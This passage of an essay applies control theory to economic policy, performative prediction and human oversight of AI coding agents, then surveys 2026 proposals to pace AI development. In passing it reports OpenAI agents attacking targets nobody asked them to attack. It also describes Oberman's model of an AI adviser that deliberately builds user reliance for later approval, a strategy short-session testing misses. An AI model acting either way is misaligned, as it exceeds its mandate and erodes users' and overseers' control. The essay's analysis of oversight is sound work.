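Expectations can also make a steerer more powerful. In *A general theory of controllability and expectations anchoring for small-open economies*, Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella (2011) extended Kalman's rank condition to economies that depend on the expected future. They found that rational expectations neutralise policy only in special cases, where a rank condition fails or a certain combination of the economy's coefficients equals exactly 1. Lucas's economy is one such case, because no expected policy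 changes its output. In other cases, an announcement acts as an extra input.

Take an economy in which

output gap now = expected gap next quarter − 0.5 × interest rate now

inflation now = expected inflation next quarter + 0.2 × output gap now

A one-off shock adds a point to this quarter's inflation, and everyone expects the economy to be on target from the third quarter onwards. The bank cuts its rate by ten points today and promises to raise it to ten points above neutral next quarter. If people believe the promise, they expect a gap of −5 and inflation of −1 next quarter. Today's gap is then −5 + 5 = 0, and today's inflation is 1 − 1 = 0. The bank has hit both targets this quarter with one instrument, whereas the bank in the economy without expectations needed two quarters.

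Next quarter the bank will have a strong reason to break its promise, because keeping it means a five-point slump after the shock has passed. Hughes Hallett and colleagues argue that people will believe announcements because the announced policies are the best available, so policymakers have no reason to depart from them. That argument fails in this example. The method needs promises that the bank will still want to keep, or some penalty for breaking them.

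In *Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability under Rational Expectations*, Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella (2008) proved that Tinbergen's rule holds unchanged under rational expectations, so a policymaker with one independent instrument per target can hit every target in every period. Yuan and Miller add that time inconsistency then disappears, because a government that already meets all its targets gains nothing by breaking its promises. In the flood plain example, a law against building would give the government the instrument it lacks.

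### How much behaviour has shifted

Lucas showed that coefficients can change, and economists then tried to find out how much they do. He had already compared 18 countries in 1973. In Argentina, where total spending was very erratic, a burst of extra spending raised prices but hardly affected output, while in the United States it raised output considerably. Producers in his model would respond this way, but very few countries in the sample had spending as erratic as Argentina's.

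Within one country the evidence is weaker. Chatelain and Ralf report that Blinder and others found little change in several key equations for the United States between 1960 and about 1980, despite large changes in inflation. They warn that the economy's own behaviour and the policy response could both have changed in ways that cancelled out. In 2003 Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found that some models without explicit expectations were more stable over time than models with them, the reverse of what many economists assumed. Glenn Rudebusch's explanation, in 2005, was that past changes in American monetary policy were modest, and that in plausible models changes of that size would shift the coefficients too little for the usual tests to detect. So the old coefficients may work for a policy close to past ones, but nobody has tested them on a radically different one.

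Economists also found ways to correct the simulations without discarding the models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* reruns existing models, including one the Federal Reserve had used, assuming that people forecast rationally under each new policy.

A more recent method, which Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf published in *Econometrica* in 2023, needs no complete model. Suppose economists have measured the effects of a surprise one-point rise in the interest rate, and separately those of a surprise announcement of a one-point rise next quarter. To estimate what an oil shock would have done under a policy that raised the rate by one more point now and two more points next quarter, they add the first effect once and the second effect twice to what actually happened. This calculation assumes that people learn the whole path of rates at the start, whereas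 an older method added a new surprise each quarter and assumed that people never noticed the pattern.

McKay and Wolf's proof requires an approximately linear economy in which people care only about the expected path of the interest rate, not the rule behind it. The producers in Lucas's model violate that condition, because how they interpret a price depends on how erratic policy is. The method also needs measured surprises about interest rates far in the future. Few of these are available, so in practice it gives approximations.

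### The observer inside the system

The Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster thought the steerer was part of the system being steered, whereas the economists had treated the steerer as outside the economy and argued about how the people inside would react. In the 1970s he distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems, which became known as *second-order cybernetics*. For example, a finance minister who forecasts a recession is part of the economy being forecast, and may bring the recession on.

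Von Foerster also contrasted trivial machines, which always give the same output for the same input, with non-trivial ones, whose inner state changes with use. With four inputs and four outputs, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible trivial machines. If the machine also has four inner states, there are 16¹⁶, or about 18 billion billion. He concluded that an outsider can't hope to work out how such a machine operates from its behaviour, and he regarded people as non-trivial. The count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because it treats every conceivable machine as equally likely. When train fares rise, most people either travel less or pay the higher fare, and a railway can learn a lot by assuming this.

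The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew a much stronger conclusion about governments. In his theory, modern society consists of separate systems such as the economy, law, science and politics, and each works only with its own distinctions, as the law does with legal and illegal, and the economy with paying and not paying. Steering means reducing a difference, as a thermostat does, and each system can reduce only differences that it defines itself. Luhmann therefore concluded that the political system can steer only itself. A jobs programme reduces the gap between the unemployment figure and the government's target, but firms notice only that their costs have changed, and they respond for their own reasons.

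Luhmann debated this in the late 1980s with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who objected that ministries, unions, firms and banks act, not systems, and that they can bargain across the boundaries between politics and the economy. Scharpf had studied how Austria, Britain, Sweden and West Germany handled the economic crisis of the 1970s under governments led by social democrats. Their results differed widely, and he attributed much of the difference to institutions. Where unions could restrain wages across the whole economy, a government could protect jobs without letting inflation get out of control.

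Scharpf has the stronger argument about steering because he can explain why some governments did better than others, which is hard to explain with a theory in which no government can steer. Luhmann's followers can reply that the Austrian economy steered itself and the government only disturbed it in ways that helped. No evidence from Austria could decide between these two descriptions.

### Soros on markets

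The investor George Soros applied the idea to prices in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Participants try to understand a situation x, which gives them a view y = f(x). They also act on their view, which changes the situation, so x = φ(y). Together these give x = φ(f(x)), so the facts people try to learn depend partly on what they believe. Soros called this *reflexivity*.

His examples include the American conglomerate boom of the 1960s. Suppose a company has a million shares, earns $1 on each, and trades at $40 because investors expect fast growth. It buys another company that also earns $1 million but is worth only $10 million, and pays with 250,000 new shares. Earnings per share rise to $2 million / 1.25 million = $1.60, though neither business sells more than before. If investors still pay 40 times earnings, the share price rises to $64, and a similar purchase would take fewer new shares.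 Investors' belief in growth therefore raises earnings per share, until the share price falls and the process reverses.

Under rational expectations, beliefs and facts agree. Soros thought markets often move away from this state for long periods. But he gave no measure of how strongly beliefs feed back into facts, so his theory explains a boom more easily than it predicts one.

### Retraining a model that people react to

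Computer scientists have since developed such a measure for predictions made by machines. Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt called their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction* because the prediction helps bring about what it predicts. Once a bank starts scoring loan applicants, for example, they learn which habits raise the score. Like the planners who kept re-estimating the economy, the bank then retrains its model on the new data, and people adjust again.

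Perdomo and colleagues proved that the process settles, and does so quickly, if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the strength of the reaction, the most the population's data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the model's errors grow as it moves away from the best fit, and β how strongly a shift in the data affects that fit. The condition requires people's reaction to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the resting point by at most εβ/γ. They also gave examples in which retraining never settles when the condition fails.

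A simple example is a navigation app that predicts the travel time on one road. Drivers avoid the road when the app predicts delays, and the forecast matches the actual travel time at 40 minutes. The app first predicts 38 minutes, then always predicts the most recent actual time. For a forecast that minimises squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the forecasts are sure to converge only if the actual time changes by less than one minute for each minute's change in the forecast.

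| Forecast | Each extra minute predicted cuts the real time by 0.5 | Each extra minute predicted cuts the real time by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 41 | 43 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| 5 | 39.9 | 29.9 |
| 6 | 40.1 | 55.2 |

In the second case, the app can settle on an accurate forecast by correcting less, as the heater with old readings could. If it moves its forecast only 40 per cent of the way towards the last result, the forecast goes from 38 to 40 minutes and stays there. Correcting less doesn't help if people's reactions reinforce the prediction, as with Soros's conglomerates. If each extra minute predicted added 1.5 minutes to the real time, a forecast of 38 would produce a real time of 37, and even a small step towards that result would move the forecast further from 40.

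Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in 2021 that the model retraining settles on can be the best fit to the data it produces and still do much worse than one chosen with people's reactions in mind. Kydland and Prescott's consistent policy has the same problem. In 2022 Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the analysis to populations that adjust gradually, so that current data reflect several past models. Retraining can still settle with such populations, but a steerer who measures the reaction straight after a change will underestimate it.

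The hardest quantity to obtain is ε. An app can show different forecasts to similar groups of drivers and compare the results, but a government considering a new pension system would have to try several systems on the same country.

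## Apply the tests to AI agents working faster than people can check

A government can't try several pension systems on one country, but a company that lets AI agents write its software has a record of every change, who checked it and whether anyone later undid it. Programmers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before anyone *merges* it (adds it to the shared code). The company's engineers steer the code, and their input is the decision to accept a change, refuse it or ask for a different one.

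### When agents write the code

In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of merging twice as many pull requests per person within a year, and let them spend as much as they liked on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of its developers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, and AI wrote about nine in ten of them. AI may not have caused all of the rise, as a comparison of developers with their colleagues in the same month put its effect at about 1.46 times.

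| | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that another person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so there were about twice as many for each reviewer. The requests were also longer, so each reviewer would have had to read about 3.6 times as much code (3.1/1.5 × 61/35) to keep reading everything. Instead, the typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The share of requests that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total tripled, so the number of these requests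 rose roughly ninefold.

Code quality doesn't seem to have suffered so far. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because such figures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that works but has become hard to maintain. The number of reversals still grew because the total number of pull requests grew. At the level of AI use common by April 2026, they estimate that each developer's reversals rose by 1.4 times.

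This is one company with generous budgets and a public target, so other firms may differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI were reviewed by someone other than the request's author, much as in early 2024. The rate for requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Among what the study calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests people running many agents at once, the rate fell below 30 per cent. That group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so agents can't explain all of the difference. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines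 on every kind of request, including those with no trace of AI.

Review is even less common in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged changes that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in a project got these changes merged faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. When people wrote changes without AI, core members got theirs merged faster and with less scrutiny.

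The AI company Anthropic has published larger figures about itself, which nobody outside has checked. According to its *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. But they are a fair measure of how much there is to read. If engineers spent a quarter of their day reviewing code in 2024, they could now review all day and still have only half as much time for each line. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

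### Which test fails first

The software company passes the early tests. Its engineers can reject any change or remove it later, so they can still reach the goals they set for the code. Every change has to pass through the merge, so they can act there. Ashby's law isn't an obstacle either, because rejecting a bad change works whatever is wrong with it.

The company fails the test of how fast its people can work. The typical reviewer commented on about three requests a month even as the work doubled, which suggests a limit. This worsens the results on two other tests, information and delay. Between 85 and 91 per cent of requests eventually merged, so a bare yes or no carries at most about 0.6 bits, and most of what reviewers could tell an author was in the comments they no longer wrote. Delay also grew. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of requests with a written human comment took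 more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. This rose to 114 hours at the peak in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more requests skipped this kind of review.

Better agents don't necessarily let one person supervise more of them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum copy of the company's findings about its own coding agent, reports that the longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Suppose a 25-minute run produces a change that takes 10 minutes to check. The fan-out is then 25/10 + 1 = 3.5 agents per person. If a 45-minute run also took 10 minutes to check, the fan-out would rise to 5.5. But if the change grows by the same factor as the median pull request did at He's company, checking takes 17.4 minutes and the fan-out is only 3.6.

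Supervisors can escape this limit by checking less. A coding agent normally asks for permission before actions such as running a command, but users can have these requests approved automatically, without anyone reading them. Anthropic found that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent. They have gone from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, which works only if they notice when something goes wrong.

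### How well people catch AI errors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe what effective oversight would involve. The least demanding kind is taking over when the system fails. It is harder to spot the system's errors, and hardest to rely on it only when it is right, so that person and machine together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that oversight fails easily. Overseers miss wrong outputs, step in ineffectively and add errors and biases of their own. The researchers are most concerned about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

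In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked four groups of three people with the right expertise, from computer science and psychology, to oversee an AI system that had graded student answers. Each person had a sample solution, 82 answers with the AI's marks, and 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds per answer. At the reading rates that Zheng and Meister report, that is enough time to read roughly 80 to 130 words, with none left to compare the answer with the solution. Many participants tried to check every answer anyway and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops explored what overseers need from a screen and didn't measure how many errors people catch.

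The figures people usually quote are older. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots erred about 55 per cent of the time when an automated aid was wrong, even though they had the information to detect the fault in front of them. A code reviewer has more time than a pilot but far more to read, so we can't assume the same rate applies. The article also extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills to judgement. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The article offers no measurements of how quickly lawyers or programmers lose this skill.

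### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if AI replaced people throughout society, as it is replacing them in writing code. Their argument doesn't assume that AI will rebel or suddenly become much more capable. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long without harming themselves. They call this second influence implicit, and think we underrate it because we have never seen a society without it.

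They develop this argument most fully for the economy. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. People have money to spend mainly because employers need their work. If AI does the work instead, money stops flowing to workers by default, and they lose both their wages and the threat of a strike. A state funded by taxes on AI profits likewise has little reason to represent its citizens. It may also be able to use AI to shape their culture, which would make it harder for them to organise. Each change makes the others easier, because firms that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on influencing politics and public opinion.

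Competition drives the process because a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind firms that don't. The software company similarly met its target partly by having work bypass its reviewers.

Several of the tests would not detect this change. Citizens could still vote and customers could still choose, so a map of who influences whom would look the same. The rank in Kalman's test would also stay the same, since an influence that has shrunk to a tenth is still not zero. The control energy, however, would rise sharply. If a day's strike does a tenth of the damage it used to, workers have to strike for ten times as many days to exert the same pressure, and the energy, which squares the inputs, goes up a hundredfold.

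Implicit influence, by contrast, corrects mistakes without anyone deciding to. Suppose a government's own incentives would widen the gap between its actions and its people's needs by a tenth each year, but its dependence on willing workers and taxpayers narrows the gap by a fifth. The gap then shrinks by a tenth a year and stays within bounds even if voters send no information. If the government no longer needs people, the gap grows by a tenth a year. By the data-rate theorem, containing it takes 0.14 bits a year, and an election among eight equally likely parties supplies 0.75, so voting is still enough. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do. If the gap grew by 70 per cent a year, voters would need 0.77 bits, slightly more than the election supplies. Nobody has measured these rates for a real government. An analyst looking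 for the loss of implicit influence would watch for abuses that used to correct themselves but no longer do.

The analyst would also have to look at the economy and the state together. Suppose the gap in each is 80 per cent of its own gap the year before plus 30 per cent of the other's. Either gap would shrink by a fifth a year on its own, but if the two start out equal, their effect on each other makes both grow by a tenth a year.

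GDP doesn't measure how much people steer the economy. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while they decide less and less of what the economy does. If an economy grows from 100 to 200 while the household share of spending falls from 70 to 40 per cent, household spending still rises from 70 to 80. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy. An observer who sees only GDP can't distinguish either case from ordinary prosperity. Wages and household spending as shares of the economy are better measures, and they measure different things. If wages fall but a basic income or company shares keep household spending up, people can still steer the economy as customers, but employers no longer need them.

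### An adviser that people stop checking

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a similar loss in one person. The loss can happen even with an AI that can only give advice, which seems safe because people are free to ignore it. In Oberman's example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and nothing has felt like a loss.

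In the model, ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest is what the person would have done anyway. After each round,

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, for example, ε rises from zero to 0.6 in ten rounds and levels off at 0.83. Oberman proves that the higher ε is, the less the person can be sure of achieving whatever the adviser says, provided that the adviser is able to recommend anything the person might do.

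An adviser rewarded for approval in each round may have a reason to build reliance deliberately, because reliance can bring more approval later. Suppose a message that builds reliance loses one point of approval now and gains a tenth of a point in every later round. Sending it is worthwhile only if more than ten rounds remain. In Oberman's worked example, the best strategy is to answer plainly in sessions of fifteen rounds and to cultivate reliance in sessions of sixteen. The reward is the same in both, so a developer who tested the adviser only in short sessions would see nothing wrong. Screening single messages doesn't solve the problem, because a message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person was going to do. The developer can tell how large ε has become only from cases where the advice differs from the person's own choice.

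Oberman calls the equation a caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from an odd turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route. It also assumes the adviser doesn't change what the person wants. The results are theorems, without data from real users, so they can't show how quickly people come to rely on an AI system. The silent approvals at the software company look like a rising ε, though some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and had no comments.

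### What people can leave unchecked

One objection to these concerns is that steerers need enough variety only for the outcomes they care about. The steady share of reversals at He's company supports this, but only for faults that show up soon. Code that is slowly becoming impossible to maintain can look fine for a long time, as the soil under the Prussian spruces did throughout the first crop.

People also steer many things they can't follow in detail. Shareholders see a few pages of accounts, and shoppers see a price. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that this has worked because firms were full of people who could refuse orders, leave or ask for more pay. The disagreement is about how much people have steered explicitly and how much of their influence came from being needed. States that live on oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes are the nearest thing to a test. In 2001 the political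 scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth went with less democracy. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Even oil states need soldiers, clerks and police, so neither result shows what would happen in a state that could run without people.

AI can act faster than people can check, but it can also give them more ways to respond. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic's engineers had missed all the bugs behind past incidents on its website, and the company found that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of them. In a separate analysis of how people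 use its coding agent, Anthropic concludes that agents do better work for people who understand the subject, which suggests that agents extend expertise more than they replace it.

Whether such tools improve control depends on whether people keep checking too. Suppose careful human reviewers catch half of all serious bugs, and an automated reviewer catches a third of those they miss. Together they catch two thirds. But if the automated reviewer also catches a third of all serious bugs, and people stop reviewing because they have it, the company catches only a third, down from half before it had the tool. He and colleagues found that automated review at their company partly replaced human review instead of only adding to it.

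The last objection is that people can keep their goals while they delegate the details. Chin and colleagues agree that someone can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. They don't think people have to control AI systems as such, as long as they can still set goals and reach them. Oberman's driver, for example, can no longer find the way but still chooses where to go, and can see on arrival whether the directions worked. A citizen whose pension an agent has calculated may not be able to tell whether the figure is right, because a wrong one looks much the same.

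## Choose what to change when control falls short

A citizen who can't tell whether an agent has calculated her pension correctly could ask for a simpler formula, an independent auditor, or her own AI assistant to check the sum. These remedies address different shortfalls and have different drawbacks.

| Shortfall | Changes that help | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Slow the process, or agree the response beforehand | Lost trade or progress, and rules that fit unforeseen events badly |
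| Too few responses | Standardise or separate the parts, or let local bodies decide | Faults that hit everyone at once, less mutual help, long negotiations |
| Too little sight | Require reports and bring in outside auditors | Paperwork, and auditors who please whoever pays them |
| Too much work | Delegate to AI assistants | Someone has to check the assistants |

### Halting the market

A trading halt slows the process by a rule agreed beforehand. After the Flash Crash, American regulators and exchanges extended such halts to every share. Since 2013, trading in a large company's shares normally pauses for five minutes if quotes stay for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5 per cent above and below the recent average price. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, again at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent.

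The market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members ran the system they were judging, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without halts.

China's experience was much worse. From 4 January 2016, its exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes when the main index had fallen 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. The market reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it reached the first within 15 minutes of opening and the second within minutes of resuming, and regulators then suspended the rule. People who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang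 Wang and Hao Xing found it in a theoretical model in which some investors buy shares with borrowed money. These investors have to cut their debts before trading stops, so they sell more as the price nears the limit.

China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two American limits, so anyone still holding shares after China's first halt could expect the second almost at once. This narrower gap may explain much of the difference, although individual investors also do far more of the trading in China.

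Halting only part of a market can disrupt trading in the rest. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders value funds by the shares in them, and use funds to offset the risk of holding those shares, so each pause made other shares or funds harder to price.

### Taxes and benefits that respond by themselves

When people lose pay, they owe less income tax, and many can claim unemployment benefit. Economists call such rules *automatic stabilisers*, because they support spending in a slump without a new government decision. Mathias Dolls, Clemens Fuest and Andreas Peichl estimated in 2012 that if everyone's income fell by the same percentage, taxes and benefits would absorb 38 per cent of the loss in the European Union and 32 per cent in the United States. If the loss came through unemployment, they would absorb 47 and 34 per cent.

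These figures are about household income. In 2016 Alisdair McKay and Ricardo Reis modelled how households, firms and the central bank react to one another, and found that American stabilisers had done little to reduce fluctuations in total output. The stabilisers helped more when interest rates could not fall any further, which suggests that much of their effect at other times duplicates the central bank's work.

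In the two-variable economy, a bank that applied its rule to figures two quarters old made the swings roughly double with each cycle. Suppose stabilisers reduce the share of a boom or slump that carries over to the next quarter from 0.8 to 0.5. With the same rule and equally old figures, the swings now shrink by about 3 per cent a quarter. But stabilisers also cushion the slumps that the bank causes on purpose, so a one-point rate rise lasting one quarter eventually lowers inflation by 0.2 points instead of half a point.

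Automatic rules also work only as well as the systems that carry them out. In 2020 the US Congress wanted to replace the full wages of people who lost work because of the pandemic. Many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's wage, so Congress added a flat $600 a week, and most recipients got more than their old wages.

### Fewer disturbances, or more people to respond

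Like Beer's attenuators, standardising lets fewer kinds of trouble reach the manager. A hospital group that replaces twelve makes of ventilator with one needs one stock of spare parts and one training course, but a fault in that make then affects every ward. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries on the same day.

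Separating the parts of a system keeps faults from spreading. Suppose ten towns each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a power failure in any month. If they share a grid on which every failure spreads, each town loses power in 9.6 per cent of months. Switches that cut the connections reduce this to 1 per cent, but a town that is cut off can't draw power from its neighbours.

A steerer can also hand decisions to people closer to the problem. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what she and others called *polycentric* governance, in which many bodies make and enforce rules, each for its own part of a problem. One of her cases was West Basin, a body of groundwater under coastal Los Angeles. By the 1940s, cities, companies and water suppliers were pumping out more than rain replaced, and seawater was seeping in. Anyone who cut back alone would have given up water while the others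 went on pumping.

The pumpers formed an association, and some of them sued the rest in 1945. The lawsuit produced an agreed account of how much water there was and who had taken it, which the parties used to negotiate limits on pumping. A court confirmed the limits in 1961. Several bodies shared the work of managing the water, so none had to respond to every kind of trouble. After the court's decision, a state official published how much each party pumped. A new district, created by voters in 1959, charged for pumping and bought water to refill the ground, and a county agency injected fresh water along the coast to keep the sea out.

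Agreement took sixteen years, so this approach would be too slow for a problem that doubles every week. West Basin also had a clear boundary, a limited number of pumpers and a court with authority over them all. Ostrom found that clear boundaries and monitors who answer to the users were common where such arrangements lasted. No court has authority over everyone who pollutes the air, so polycentric climate governance has to rely much more on persuasion and treaties.

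### Auditors and who pays them

A steerer who can't see enough can require people to report, but the people who write the reports may benefit from false ones. Outside auditors help only if they don't benefit from false reports too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

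The reform needed someone to raise the fund and check the checkers. It also needed a regulator that would act on the readings.

### Assistants for the overseer

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes to its software a week, ten of them with serious faults, and its engineers have time to read 50. If they choose at random, they will see one faulty change every two weeks on average. An assistant that picks 50 changes including eight of the faulty ones would let them see sixteen times as many.

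The engineers then see only what the assistant picks, so they need a way to notice if it gets worse. Reading ten of the rejected changes each week would turn up about one missed fault a year, too few to show a trend. Planting known faults would reveal a decline sooner. If the engineers plant five a week, the assistant should catch about 16 of the 20 in four weeks, and the engineers would notice if that fell to ten. But planted faults test only for the kinds of mistake somebody has thought of.

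Chin and colleagues' requirement that goals agree also applies to the assistant. Its developer shapes its goals and can change them with an update, so the company's control depends partly on that developer. If the same developer also made the agents, the assistant may miss the same problems they do. The company could buy its assistant elsewhere, but would still need engineers who can judge its work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills as soon as they think AI will take over a task, which may be before AI can do it. The people who should check the assistant's work might then never learn the skills they need to do so.

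### Pacing AI development

Several 2026 proposals to slow AI development are attempts to lower its growth rate relative to the time its overseers take to respond. If testing a new model and acting on the result takes 30 days, the limit of 1.44 doubling times requires the danger to take at least 21 days to double, and Stein's stricter limit of 0.23 requires about 130. As with an epidemic, halving the delay would help as much as halving the growth rate. Nobody has shown that the danger from AI grows at a steady rate, so these figures only illustrate how delay and growth are related.

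In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatories in its online version. It asks the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, but doesn't call for a slowdown. The signatories want these tools because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In control theory terms, the tools would be an input that nobody has yet.

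Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that the prevention of risks can keep up. He had two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

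1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much as employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The evaluators shorten the delay because they can see a problem before a model's release, while the agreements would slow the growth. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He says an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. But he also forecasts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, so many people might die for each year that a pause delays those cures.

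Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

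OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at some competitive disadvantage to itself. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using it to develop later models, except in safety work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the 14-day wait could grow over time.

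Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models has to wait before it can help build the next, 14 days allows at most 26 generations a year, and 60 to 90 days allows four to six. The 14-day wait hardly matters while a generation takes months, but it would stop the cycle from speeding up without limit.

A waiting period doesn't limit how much each generation of models improves on the last, so *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, also calls for a law to pace the frontier itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), an agency would block models above certain levels of ability unless their safety had improved to match. Amodei's essay doesn't say what those levels should be.

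OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. It favours measuring capability by *perplexity*, which is how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, so this measure, too, is controlled by the companies being assessed.

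Opponents object to the regulator as well as the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who says that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it off. Le Pogam also expects established laboratories to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, let American states set stricter rules, and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. This would divide oversight among several bodies, but large companies could still influence the agency that sets the levels.

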